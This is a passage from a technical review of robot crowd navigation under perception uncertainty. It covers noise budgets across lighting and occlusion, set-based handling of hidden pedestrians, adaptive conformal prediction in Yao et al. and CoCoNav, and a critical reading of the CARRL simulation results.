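Rapid changes in the budget can make the robot switch repeatedly between actions. In the two-input example, the robot drives straight on with a budget of (0.3, 0) and turns with (0.3, 0.1), so it would alternate between the two if the velocity limit switched between 0 and 0.1 m/s at every step. A sensible precaution is to raise a limit immediately but lower it only after conditions have been better for a few seconds.

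### How light affects each sensor

An ordinary camera depends on light from the scene, and part of its noise comes from the random arrival of photons. With a hundredth of the light, this noise is ten times larger relative to the signal. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. If a robot turns at one radian per second during an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the image smears by almost 2 degrees, or about 13 cm for a person 4 m away.

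A stereo camera also has to match points between two noisy images. Its depth error is roughly

z² · e / (f · B)

where z is the distance, e the matching error in pixels, f the focal length in pixels and B the separation between the lenses. With f = 600 and B = 5 cm, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel gives a depth error of 13 cm at 4 m. If poor light doubles the matching error, the depth error doubles to 27 cm. Some depth cameras project an infrared pattern that gives them something to match in the dark, but the pattern fades with distance and sunlight can drown it out.

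Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness alone has little effect on its distance measurements. Strong sunlight can be worse because it adds background light. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drove their robot on an outdoor terrace. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, they list missed detections and their flat-scanning lidar's sensitivity to lighting as limitations.

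Radar does not need light either, but it measures direction less precisely than distance. A direction error of 2 degrees shifts the measured position of someone 10 m away by 35 cm sideways, by day or night. A thermal camera detects the contrast between a warm body and its surroundings, so it can work better on a cold night than on a hot afternoon. A single thermal camera does not measure distance, but software can roughly estimate it from where the person's feet appear in the image. For a camera 1 m above the ground, an error of half a degree can make someone 10 m away appear almost 1 m farther away.

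These rough calculations do not replace measurements. A developer still needs to repeat the calibration in daylight, at dusk and in darkness. The calibration should record position errors and missed detections separately, because they can change independently. For example, *CoCoNav*, a system for moving through crowds by Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), uses a four-legged robot that finds pedestrians in camera images and measures their distance with a lidar. In the dark, the lidar could still measure distance accurately, but if the camera software missed a person, the robot would have no position for that person to put in the observation vector.

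Occasional missed detections also cause delay. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row before it reports a new person. If the detector finds that person in 90% of readings, this takes 3.7 readings on average. At 50%, it takes 14. At ten readings a second, the delay increases from about 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. This assumes that misses are independent, but the detector may miss someone in dark clothes in every reading until they are close.

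A filter against false alarms can make this worse. The tracker used by Yao and colleagues keeps a track only if the detector found the person in more than 90% of the readings since the track began. This removes spurious tracks, but if poor light reduced the detection rate for a real pedestrian to 85%, the tracker would eventually drop that pedestrian's track too.

### A budget for each condition

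The simplest adaptive budget is a table with a row for each condition. The engineer measures the errors in each condition and calculates the limits as before. The robot then uses a light meter, the camera's exposure setting or a classifier to choose a row.

The table below extends the sidewalk budget. It assumes, for illustration, that position errors are 1.5 times as large in dim light and twice as large in darkness. The velocity limits and the allowance for delay grow in proportion.

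| Light | Position, forward | Position, sideways | Velocity, forward | Velocity, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.53 m | 0.21 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Dim | 0.75 m | 0.32 m | 0.54 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Dark | 0.98 m | 0.42 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.34 m/s |

The limit on the distance to the pedestrian also has to grow, from 0.58 m in good light to 1.07 m in darkness. The forward position limit was already large in good light, so in darkness this robot would probably need a better sensor as well as a bigger budget.

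Every added condition needs its own data. With four distance ranges, three light levels and two degrees of occlusion, the table has 24 rows. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.25% of errors exceed a limit, an engineer needs about 240 independent samples in each row, with none above the limit. The whole table therefore needs about 5,760 samples.

A learned noise model avoids separate rows. It is a neural network that takes in the conditions, such as brightness and distance, and predicts the standard deviation σ of the error. For each calibration sample with error e, training reduces

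e²/(2σ²) + log σ

The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a σ that is too large. If the training conditions never vary, the best σ² is the average of e². With varied conditions, the network can learn how the error depends on each of them and interpolate between measured conditions. Outside the measured range its prediction may be badly wrong. For example, a network trained only in daylight may predict a small error at night when the actual error is large.

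An engineer can train several networks on different samples of the same data and use differences between their outputs as one warning sign. The outputs should be similar in familiar conditions and often differ in unfamiliar ones, so the robot can widen its budget when they differ. But networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake.

### When the robot misjudges the light

If the robot uses the good-light row in darkness, its limits are half as large as they should be, so they cover only 1.25 standard deviations instead of the table's 2.5. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, and we leave out the allowances for body size and delay, the chance that all four position and velocity errors stay within their limits falls from 95% to 39%.

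Average coverage can hide this. Suppose it is actually dark 5% of the times that the robot judges the light to be good. Its overall coverage when it uses the good-light row is still 92%, but the failures are concentrated in the dark, where it also detects fewer people.

The opposite mistake, using the dark row in good light, keeps the certificate valid but makes the robot too cautious. When the condition is uncertain, the robot can therefore use the largest limit for each entry among the conditions it has not ruled out. The chance that the budget fails is then at most the chance that the robot has ruled out the true condition, plus the table's usual failure rate. The light at the pedestrian also matters more than the light at the robot, because a robot under a street lamp may be sensing someone in deep shadow.

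### Partly hidden pedestrians

When part of a person is visible, the person has an entry in the observation vector, so the robot can widen its limits. The amount depends on how the software estimates the person's position. If someone steps out from behind a parked car and a strip of their body 0.2 m wide is visible, software that takes the middle of that strip as the person's position will place them too far from the car. For body radii of 0.2 m to 0.4 m, the true centre is 0.1 m to 0.3 m closer to the car than the estimate.

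A sideways limit of 0.3 m around the estimate would cover this. But the box is symmetric, so it would also include 0.3 m on the open side, where the person's centre cannot be. A better estimate places the centre 0.3 m, the default radius, inward from the visible outer edge of the body. The true centre is then within 0.1 m of the estimate, before adding sensor error. This only works if the software identifies what it detects as part of a person.

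The velocity error is more serious. As the person walks out at 1.4 m/s, the outer edge of the visible strip moves at that speed but the inner edge stays at the corner of the car, so the middle moves at only 0.7 m/s. A tracker that follows the middle would underestimate the person's speed by half for 0.43 seconds, until a body 0.6 m wide is fully in view. If it fits velocity to the last second of positions, the error lasts for about another second. During that time the sideways velocity limit should be at least 0.7 m/s, four times the limit for good light.

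A person the robot has already seen can also disappear, for example by walking behind a van. The tracker may then assume that they keep moving at their last known velocity. If they were walking at 1.4 m/s and stop just after disappearing, the estimate is wrong by 1.4 m after one second, or by 2.8 m if they turn back at the same speed. No useful noise budget can grow this fast. However, if the sensors show that the sidewalk is empty at both ends of the van, the person must still be behind it. A method can use this information if it tracks a set of possible positions instead of a box around a single estimate.

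### People the sensors have not seen

If a pedestrian has been hidden from the start, the robot has no input for that person whose noise budget it could widen. It could add an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the blind spot, with velocity limits that allow for walking in any direction. The network of Lütjens and colleagues accepts only one other agent, so an imaginary person would take the place of a real one. Even a network that accepts many people may predict poor Q-values for an imaginary one who never moves from a corner, because it has learned from encounters with real pedestrians.

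Set-based methods assume instead that anyone who could be hidden may actually be there. Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff developed a method of this kind for road traffic, which also uses traffic rules to limit where other road users may go. The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Mark every area that the sensors cannot see and that is large enough to hold a person.
2. Choose the highest speed at which a hidden person might move, say 2 m/s.
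3. For each future time t, expand the hidden areas by 2t metres plus the radius of a body. The result contains every place that a hidden person could occupy at that time.
4. Accept only a plan that stays clear of these places, or that lets the vehicle stop before reaching them.

The hidden set can shrink as the vehicle moves. Anyone hidden now must have been in the same hidden area or another one a moment ago, so the planner can expand the old hidden set by the distance a person could have walked since, then remove any space the sensors now see is empty. If the vehicle saw half a second ago that the space behind a car was empty, a person moving at up to 2 m/s can be at most 1 m inside it now.

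This guarantee depends on the assumed top speed and on correctly identifying empty space, but not on the probability that someone is there. A child running at 4 m/s could leave a set calculated for a top speed of 2 m/s. If the detector misses someone standing in plain view, the planner may count that spot as empty. In poor light, the "seen" area should therefore extend only as far as the detector reliably finds people, even if nothing blocks the view.

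Assuming that people follow traffic rules makes the sets smaller, so the vehicle slows down less often. If the planner assumes that pedestrians cross only at marked crossings, the vehicle needs no special caution near most parked cars, but the guarantee then doesn't cover anyone who steps out between them.

### How fast to pass a blind spot

A vehicle can stop in time if

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ d

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes, b its braking deceleration and d the distance at which a hidden person could come into view. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. The highest speed that satisfies the inequality is

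v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With t = 0.5 s and b = 6 m/s², this gives 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) for d = 10 m and 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) for d = 5 m. Halving the distance reduces the speed by just over a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

| Case | Delay | Deceleration | Speed for 10 m | Speed for 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8.4 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| Slippery road | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 7.2 m/s | 4.6 m/s |
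| Detection takes 1 s longer | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 5.2 m/s | 2.9 m/s |

The last row adds one second of delay, as in the earlier example where the detector found a person in half of the readings instead of 90%. This extra delay lowers the safe speed far more than the larger position error does. If the person could be 0.5 m closer than measured, the safe speed for 5 m only falls from 5.3 to 4.9 m/s.

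The formula assumes that the person steps into the vehicle's path but does not walk towards the vehicle. At 5.3 m/s, the vehicle takes about 1.4 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.9 m. That distance must also be subtracted from d.

CARRL's simulated robot could not follow such a speed limit because it could change only its heading. A developer would have to add speeds to the list of actions or put the limit in a separate controller. The controller is easier to check because it does not depend on what the network has learned about blind corners.

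### Learning the limits from recent errors

A table of conditions covers only the conditions that someone thought to measure. Conformal prediction can instead set a limit from errors the system has already made. In the basic version, an engineer who wants 90% coverage from 99 past errors sorts them by size and takes the 90th smallest. If the next error comes from the same process as the past ones, it falls within this limit at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If the light changes, the past errors are no longer representative and the guarantee does not apply.

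Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the limit during operation. It adjusts the accepted miss rate after each step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage, and α(t) is the rate used to choose the limit at step t. If the actual error exceeded the limit (a miss), err(t) is 1, and otherwise (a hit) it is 0. The step size γ sets how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the next limit, and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

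This balance is the source of the guarantee. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate = α + (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

When α(t) is zero or less, the method sets an infinite limit. No error can exceed that limit, so α(t) must then rise, and in this example it never falls below −0.045. If α(1) is 0.1, there can be at most 12 misses in the first 100 steps, and the average miss rate approaches 10% as T grows. The proof makes no assumption about the errors, so it holds even if the light fails halfway through.

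The guarantee doesn't restrict when misses occur. A useless method that set an infinite limit nine times out of ten and a limit of zero the tenth time would also have about 90% average coverage. A more realistic failure starts with someone standing still. If the forecasts of their position are correct for 80 steps, α(t) rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the limit shrinks. If the person then suddenly walks off, 12 misses in a row are possible before the limit becomes infinite. At ten steps a second, 12 steps take 1.2 seconds, long enough for the person to walk 1.7 m.

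Infinite limits are also a problem, because a planner that treats one as a strict constraint has no feasible path. Starting from α(t) = 0.1, three misses in a row are enough to cause an infinite limit.

### Forecast error is not sensor error

To apply the update, the robot must determine whether the last error exceeded its limit. It can check a forecast of where someone will be in one second by comparing it with its measurement one second later. It can't check the measurement itself this way, because it has no access to the person's true position.

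Comparing forecasts with later measurements therefore misses some sensor errors. If a misaligned sensor shifts every position by 20 cm, it shifts both the forecast and the later measurement, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Random noise appears in the comparison, but mixed with the pedestrian's changes of direction. The resulting limit cannot replace CARRL's limit on position error. It would also count some uncertainty twice, since CARRL's network has already learned how people tend to move.

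A robot can check its sensor error indirectly by comparing a position estimate made at 6 m with a more accurate one made shortly afterwards at 3 m, after allowing for the person's movement. It can also compare the positions from two sensors. If their errors are independent with standard deviations of 15 cm and 5 cm, the typical difference is 16 cm, and a rise to 30 cm suggests that at least one sensor has got worse. Neither check detects an error that affects both measurements equally.

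*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calibrates the perception system itself. Its method accounts for how a robot's decisions change what its sensors detect, since errors recorded along one route may not represent those on another. The tests included a four-legged robot navigating indoors among objects that were absent from the calibration data. The scenes were static, with no people walking through them.

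A robot's decisions affect how nearby pedestrians move as well as its view of them. Wang et al. (2026) point out that a limit on forecast error from earlier drives may therefore not hold for a new plan. Their method forecasts the pedestrian's path for each plan and enlarges the error limit to allow for the change.

### Limits that grow when forecasts fail

Yao and colleagues use a variant of adaptive conformal inference that adjusts the error limit directly rather than the accepted miss rate. For each person and each of five future steps, the robot keeps a radius around the forecast position. If the person ends up outside the radius, it grows by 0.9γ; otherwise it shrinks by 0.1γ. With γ = 0.1 m, the radius grows by 9 cm or shrinks by 1 cm.

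If conditions suddenly require a radius 0.9 m larger, the radius takes ten misses to grow that much, or 1.7 seconds at the robot's lidar rate of six readings a second. A larger γ makes the radius adjust faster but also fluctuate more. The program therefore runs three versions, with γ set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and gives more weight to those that have performed better. As printed, the formula for judging performance penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which is the reverse of what 90% coverage requires. Measured coverage was still between 90.2% and 92.3% for all five forecast steps.

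Those figures are averages, but in the paper's plotted example, the initial radii were too small when the person first came into range, and the method needed several steps to correct them. If someone stepped out from a blind spot, the method would likewise have no past errors to learn from and little time to adapt. The starting radii, which range from 0.1 m for the first step to 0.5 m for the fifth, therefore matter more in that case than the adaptation.

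The radii go into the robot's policy as additional inputs. During training, the policy also pays a cost for entering the regions around people and their forecast positions. The main simulation had 20 people in a square 12 m on a side, all of whom ignored the robot. The researchers tested each policy in 1,250 episodes:

| Policy | Collisions, ordinary crowd | Collisions, some people rushing | Collisions, groups | Time to goal, ordinary crowd |
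|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error radii | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.9% | 12.9 s |
| Radii as inputs only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 13.4 s |
| Radii as inputs and training cost | 2.9% | 12.8% | 5.7% | 17.5 s |

In the rushing test, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s. The full method more than halved collisions, but they were still over four times as common as in the ordinary crowd. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting the radii, because most of the improvement appeared when the researchers added the training cost, and they did not test that cost with fixed radii.

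Adapting the limits could not correct a policy that had learned the wrong behaviour. The full method collided in 49.5% of episodes when the researchers trained it among people who stepped aside for the robot and then tested it among people who did not. The policy trained among people who ignored the robot did well in both settings.

Another weakness appeared in the robot trial. After a person walked around the robot and then stood still behind it, the uncertainty region shrank to almost zero in about three seconds. The small region matched the recent forecast errors, but the person could have started walking again at any time. At 1.4 m/s, they would have moved 23 cm before the next lidar reading.

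### CoCoNav and the cost of missing people

Guo and colleagues try to prevent infinite limits from stopping the robot from moving. CoCoNav also widens its limits after misses and narrows them after hits, but adds a second correction based on the running total of excess misses. This correction stays moderate unless the total becomes very large.

The planner first treats the limits as preferences rather than strict rules, so it always finds a path. A separate check then tests whether the path keeps the required clearance at all 12 forecast steps. If the path fails, the program tries alternatives such as slowing, stopping and turning. If none passes, the robot brakes and records that it had no certified action.

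CoCoNav's guarantee limits the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to someone:

share too close ≤ δ + r + (share with a missing pedestrian) + (share with no certified action)

The target miss rate is δ, and r is an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. If δ is 10%, the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of steps, and no certified action is available in 3%, the bound is 18% plus r. Unusually, the formula includes the pedestrians the detector missed, but counting them does not protect them. In darkness, the term for missed pedestrians could be larger than all the others together.

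The allowance r also shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log T, and its size depends on a tuning constant. If that constant is 1, r is still 25 percentage points after 600 steps, so the guarantee is weak for a single encounter.

CoCoNav combines the forecast errors of all visible pedestrians into one number, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and keeps that distance from each pedestrian. If the forecasts for 12 people are each wrong by 10 cm, the combined error is about 35 cm. The limit is valid for everyone at once, but the required distance increases as the crowd grows.

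Guo and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 10 m square with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, running ten trials for each of nine combinations of crowd size and movement pattern. In every combination, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most one of the ten. With 12 people crossing its path, it reached the goal in 80% of trials, compared with 10% for two planners without conformal limits. But even ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

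One comparison had the robot navigate among eight people moving in all directions. With ordinary adaptive conformal prediction, the limits repeatedly became infinite and the robot reached its goal in 20% of trials. With CoCoNav's limits, it reached the goal in every trial, taking 29 seconds on average. A simpler version without the second correction also always reached the goal and took less than a second longer, so avoiding infinite limits seems to have mattered more than the exact update rule. However, these two versions each had collisions in two of ten trials, compared with one in ten for the version with infinite limits, so reaching the goal did not always mean a safe trip.

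A planner can also avoid getting stuck by changing the coverage target. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* adjusts the confidence level so that a feasible path remains. In a tight space, this may mean accepting less confidence where the robot is closest to people.

Like Yao's method, CoCoNav limits only forecast error. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores noise in perception and in the robot's estimate of its own position. A robot using it would still need a separate allowance for both kinds of noise.

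### An alert limit from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation receivers in aircraft have long handled changing error by calculating a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed under current conditions. The receiver compares this with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the current manoeuvre. If the protection level is higher, the receiver warns the crew not to rely on the position.

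CARRL has no alert limit and always picks an action, however large the budget. With one, it would slow down or stop when the budget exceeded the limit, instead of relying on its certified bounds. For the sidewalk robot, the engineer could set the limit at the largest budget with which the robot still reliably reaches its goal in simulation.

*EIRM-RL*, by Zhang, Wang and Wen (2026), brings protection levels into reinforcement learning. It calculates

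PL = 1.96 · √(σ²(bias) + σ²(noise) + σ²(model))

The first term covers systematic sensor error. The second covers random noise, which a group of neural networks predicts for each situation, and the third measures how much those networks' predictions differ. The alert limit was 0.5 m among static obstacles and 0.3 m among moving ones.

The formula treats a systematic error as if it were random. In the high-noise training, the position bias could range from 0 to 2 m, which alone gives a protection level of 1.13 m, more than twice the alert limit. A bias of 2 m would still exceed that protection level unless the software first subtracted the average bias of 1 m. A noise budget would instead add the largest remaining bias in full.

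EIRM-RL uses the protection level mainly in training, as part of a risk score that the policy must keep low. The printed formula for this score has the wrong sign, because it makes the risk fall as the protection level rises. The noise also differs from the kind CARRL guards against, because it affects the robot's own position and velocity. The robot sees obstacles and people through a camera whose images have separate noise.

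In simulation, EIRM-RL did very well among static obstacles. Even with a position bias of 2 m, it collided in 2% of 100 test episodes, compared with 33% for an ordinary learned policy. Among moving pedestrians its collision rate rose from 9% with slight noise to 21% with moderate bias and 34% with the strongest. The ordinary policy collided in 33% of episodes at that last level, so the advantage had disappeared. (The text of the paper claims a 48% reduction, which contradicts its own results table.)

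## Simulation experiments on budget size and navigation behaviour

A larger noise budget covers more sensor error but makes the robot keep further from people. CARRL's simulations show roughly how large the budget can be before this caution outweighs the benefit.

### The pedestrian experiments

In CARRL's simulator, the robot and one other agent each had a start and a goal on open ground. The robot moved at a constant 1 m/s and could change only its heading. Its two-layer network trained for 400,000 steps on exact observations. During training the other agent sometimes gave way, but in the main tests it always walked straight to its goal.

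Everett, Lütjens and How then added errors to the other agent's observed position. An attacker could shift each coordinate by up to 0.23 m, and random noise could shift it by up to 0.5 m. CARRL's budget covered only those two coordinates. For each combination of error and budget, they ran 100 trials with each of five random seeds, which varied the starting positions, goals and radii.

With no budget, collisions increased sharply as the errors grew. Increasing the budget reduced collisions under both noise and attacks, and helped most when the errors were largest. Lütjens and colleagues found that certification lowered the reward only slightly when the observations were exact, so a small budget does little harm in that case.

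The reward rose with budgets of up to about 0.1 m and dropped significantly beyond about 0.2 m. According to the 2019 paper, the drop starts at about 0.1 m. The robot's paths show why. When it observed the other agent without error, it passed at a greater distance as its budget increased. With a budget of 2.0 m, it ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

CARRL gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, so the budget with the highest reward is not necessarily the safest. Suppose a larger budget turns three collisions into timeouts but also makes the robot miss one additional goal. The total reward falls by 0.25, although most people would accept that exchange. With a collision penalty of 1, the total would rise by 2.

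### Why the best budget follows attacks but not noise

The best budget increased with the size of the attack. When the noise was random, Everett, Lütjens and How found only a weak correlation between the best budget and the size of the noise, and Lütjens and colleagues had earlier found none.

The attack always shifts both coordinates by the full amount, in a harmful direction. An attack of 0.23 m per coordinate moves the observed position 0.33 m, to a corner of the error square. Any budget below 0.23 m leaves the true position outside the certified square, and a larger one also covers errors that never occur.

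With random noise of up to 0.5 m, the average error in each coordinate is 0.25 m, and it often shifts the pedestrian in a harmless direction. The noise also changes at every step, so the next observation may correct a bad turn. Averaged over ten steps, the error in one coordinate is typically about 0.09 m. A budget of 0.5 m would cover every error, but the reward falls at much smaller budgets. A budget of 0.2 m covers the errors in both coordinates in only 16% of observations.

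A misaligned sensor falls between these cases. Its error is a constant offset, which does not average out but does not always point in the worst direction either. Neither paper tested such an offset, so the experiments don't show how large a budget would suit one.

The simulated attacker was also at a disadvantage, because it chose observations to mislead the ordinary policy without accounting for CARRL's rule for choosing actions. The certificate holds against any attack within the budget, but an attacker who targeted CARRL and exceeded the budget might cause more collisions than occurred in the tests.

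The pattern was similar for a pole balanced on a moving cart. An attack of 0.075 on every input cut the ordinary policy's reward from 200 to 105. A budget of 0.1 restored it to 200, and much larger budgets lowered the reward steeply.

### Why large budgets make the robot too cautious

The robot may be too cautious because the pedestrian's position really is uncertain, because the certified bounds are loose, or because the network predicts poorly in unfamiliar states. A better sensor reduces the uncertainty, more computation tightens the bounds, and more training improves the predictions.

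At the largest budgets, uncertainty alone is enough to explain the behaviour. With a budget of 2.0 m, an agent observed 2.5 m straight ahead might really be 0.5 m away, so two discs of radius 0.5 m would already overlap. No change of heading could prevent that collision, so the robot would have no good option even with exact worst-case values.

The video game Pong provides cleaner evidence, because Everett, Lütjens and How could compute the exact worst case there. An attacker shifted the ball down the screen by up to 7 pixels, and the program ran the network on every ball position within the budget. Over 50 games for each combination of attack and budget, the score peaked when the budget roughly matched the attack and fell when the budget was larger, a drop that loose bounds cannot explain. Li, Panda and Xiang likewise attribute the lower certified rewards they found under too risk-averse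 training to overly cautious policies.

The earlier comparison between Fast-Lin and the slower linear program shows how loose bounds affect collision avoidance. The two methods almost always led to the same action when the budget was small, but diverged at larger budgets. Fast-Lin did slightly better when the budget was too small for the attack, because its looseness acted as a little extra budget, and slightly worse when the budget was too large. The linear program's bounds are also approximate, so exact ones might make a bigger difference.

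Loose bounds mattered more in the encounter mentioned earlier, with a position budget of 0.5 m, in which Everett, Habibi and How tightened the bounds by splitting the error square. The robot reached its goal in 9 seconds with the ordinary bounds and in 7 seconds with the tighter ones, and it avoided the other agent both times. At 1 m/s, that is a path about 2 m shorter. The position uncertainty was the same in both runs, so the loose bounds caused the delay. One encounter is not enough to establish how often splitting helps or whether it changes the collision rate. Everett's tutorial shows the same encounter, not a second test.

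Tighter bounds take longer to compute. In 2019 each decision took about 20 milliseconds, because the program queried the network separately for each of the 11 actions. Handling the actions in parallel cut the average to 1.85 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 1.62. If splitting required a hundred such calculations one after another, a decision would take about 0.19 seconds, too long for a robot that chooses an action ten times a second.

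Lütjens and colleagues suspect that much of the drop in reward came from the unfamiliar states that a large budget includes. Everett, Lütjens and How add that evasive turns can also take the robot into unfamiliar situations. States in which the two discs overlap are unfamiliar because a collision ends the episode, so the network never practised choosing actions in them. If someone passes with 10 cm to spare, a budget of 0.2 m includes such states.

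This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the network on a wider range of states. In 2021, Everett still listed how to account for poorly explored states as an open question.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot may also give up on its goal because every available movement looks unsafe. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) calls this the freezing robot problem. The robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a safe path usually exists.

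One cause is uncertainty about where people will go. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that cautious forecasts for several people can together block every path. Suppose two people stand with their centres 2 m apart, and they and the robot each have a radius of 0.3 m. The robot's centre must stay at least 0.6 m from each person's centre, which leaves it a corridor 0.8 m wide. Allowing for a position error of up to 0.4 m per person closes this corridor, although it is actually blocked only if both people are 0.4 m closer to the middle than they appear.

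Better sensors and forecasts would not fully solve the problem. Trautman argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. When a group approaches shoulder to shoulder, a robot that expects nobody to make room has to go around all of them. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Trautman's solution was to predict how people and the robot would make room for each other. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that accounted for it.

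CARRL's network can learn some of this cooperation, because two of the four kinds of agent in its training tried to avoid the robot. It may predict a good outcome for a narrow gap that another planner would reject. But a large position budget can make every gap look too narrow. The simulated robot could not stop, so with a budget of 2.0 m it drove away instead.

### Does certification differ from a larger radius?

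Enlarging the pedestrian's radius also makes a robot keep its distance, but it was more pessimistic in both example scenes from Everett, Lütjens and How mentioned earlier, producing Q-values below the certified bounds.

The difference in shape is too small to explain much of this. If the robot and pedestrian are discs of radius 0.5 m and the budget is 0.2 m, the pedestrian's radius must grow by 0.28 m to cover the corners of the error square. This makes the area that the robot's centre must avoid only about 5% larger than the square requires.

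A bigger difference is how long the uncertainty lasts. An enlarged pedestrian blocks every possible position at once for the rest of the encounter. CARRL evaluates each position separately and treats later observations as exact. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 4 m ahead, slightly to the left or right of the robot's path. In either case the robot can drive straight on for one more step and then pass on the freer side, so driving on has a high worst-case value in CARRL. The enlarged pedestrian covers both positions, so the robot needs a wider detour.

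Part of CARRL's advantage over a larger radius therefore comes from unwarranted optimism about what the robot will soon know.

The observation vector has no entry for cooperativeness, which limits the researchers' other argument, that Q-values reflect whether people tend to step aside. The network can only learn how agents with a given position, velocity and radius behaved on average in training. In the main tests, the other agent never cooperated.

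A vector budget has a clearer advantage when errors differ by direction or type because, unlike a single radius, it can allow more error in depth than sideways and can include velocity. The comparison in the two scenes supports the claim that the methods calculate different values, but neither CARRL paper compared the methods' collision rates over complete trips.

### An agent that tries to collide

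Everett, Lütjens and How also tested CARRL against an agent that tried to hit the robot. Once a second, the agent chose at random between walking straight to its goal and aiming for the robot's projected position. In the most aggressive version, it always aimed for the robot. The robot saw the agent's exact position but still allowed for position error.

More aggressive agents caused more collisions, and larger budgets reduced them. The reward improved less than in the tests with noisy observations, but some budget was better than none against every aggressive agent. The best budget also tended to be larger for more aggressive agents.

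The benefit comes from the extra clearance, not from the certificate, which covers errors in the observed position but not what the agent does next. At 1 m/s, another 0.2 m of clearance gives the robot about 0.2 seconds more to react. A budget for sensor noise may therefore also protect against some unexpected behaviour. On a real robot, however, the same margin would have to cover both, so if sensor error used up the whole 0.2 m, none would be left for a sudden turn.

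### A robot that scans until it is sure

CARRL has to choose an action at every step, however uncertain it is. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) simulates a robot that can wait and collect more evidence instead. The robot moves through a grid of 0.5 m cells with fixed obstacles and no pedestrians.

Each scan gives a noisy reading for every visible cell, averaging 1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. The robot adds up the evidence and moves only when it has enough to certify every new cell its body would enter. If the noise matches the model, the chance of a collision during a whole trip is at most 5%. This limit applies directly to collisions, unlike CARRL's certificate.

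In the main test of 324 trips, the robot that scanned until sure always reached its goal without a collision and took 123 scans on average. A robot that took four scans at every position also completed every trip, but needed 224. With only one scan per position, 8.6% of trips ended in a collision. With the same route-planning settings for both methods, scanning until sure saved 71% of the scans when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.6, but only 14% when it was 1.2.

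Korchi and Waga then ran two stress tests of 54 trips each:

| Condition | Method | Reached goal | Collided | Stopped, found no route or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger random noise | Scan until sure | 40 | 0 | 14 |
| Stronger random noise | Four scans per position | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | Scan until sure | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Persistent bias | Four scans per position | 30 | 7 | 17 |

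The stronger noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, and the robot knew this value. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, the robot needs an evidence score of about 15.5 to certify a free cell. With a standard deviation of 0.9, each scan adds about 2.5 to the score, so six or seven scans are usually enough. At 1.5, each scan adds only about 0.9, so certification takes about 17 scans on average, and the robot gives up after 32 scans at one position. About one in thirty free cells would still lack a certificate after those 32 scans if the robot saw them only from that position. A long trip passes through many cells, so some trips end early even though the path is free.

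More scans do not remove a persistent bias. If the readings for a free cell are always 1 too high, they average zero, and the robot can never verify that the cell is free. If the readings for an occupied cell are always 2 too low, they look exactly like those of a free cell, so the robot could certify an obstacle as empty space. The collision guarantee therefore does not apply in this condition. The verifying robot had no collisions, but it did not complete any trips.

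Pedestrians would make waiting less useful. At ten scans a second, seven scans take 0.7 seconds, enough time for someone to walk about 1 m. The robot would also have to withdraw its certificates as people moved into cells that had been empty.

### A left turn with altered observations

Another alternative to certification is to train the policy on altered observations. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The policy received the car's speed and heading and the distance, direction and velocity of six nearby vehicles, and controlled only the car's acceleration.

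During training, a second network learned to alter the observations over several steps to cause a collision. The method, called IGCARL, is separate from CARRL despite the similar name. It trains the policy to avoid actions with a high collision risk and to act similarly with and without the alterations. The researchers tested each policy in 200 episodes and counted a success when the car completed the turn without a collision:

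| Largest change to an input | Ordinary policy (SAC) | Earlier robust method (DARRL) | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The same number limits the change in distance, direction and velocity, so it cannot be converted directly into metres. IGCARL helped most under the two stronger attacks, where its success rate was 17 to 19 percentage points higher than DARRL's. The abstract's improvement of "at least 27.9%" is relative to DARRL's success rate and leaves out the weakest attack, where IGCARL did slightly worse. Without an attack, the IGCARL car drove about 4% more slowly than the ordinary one.

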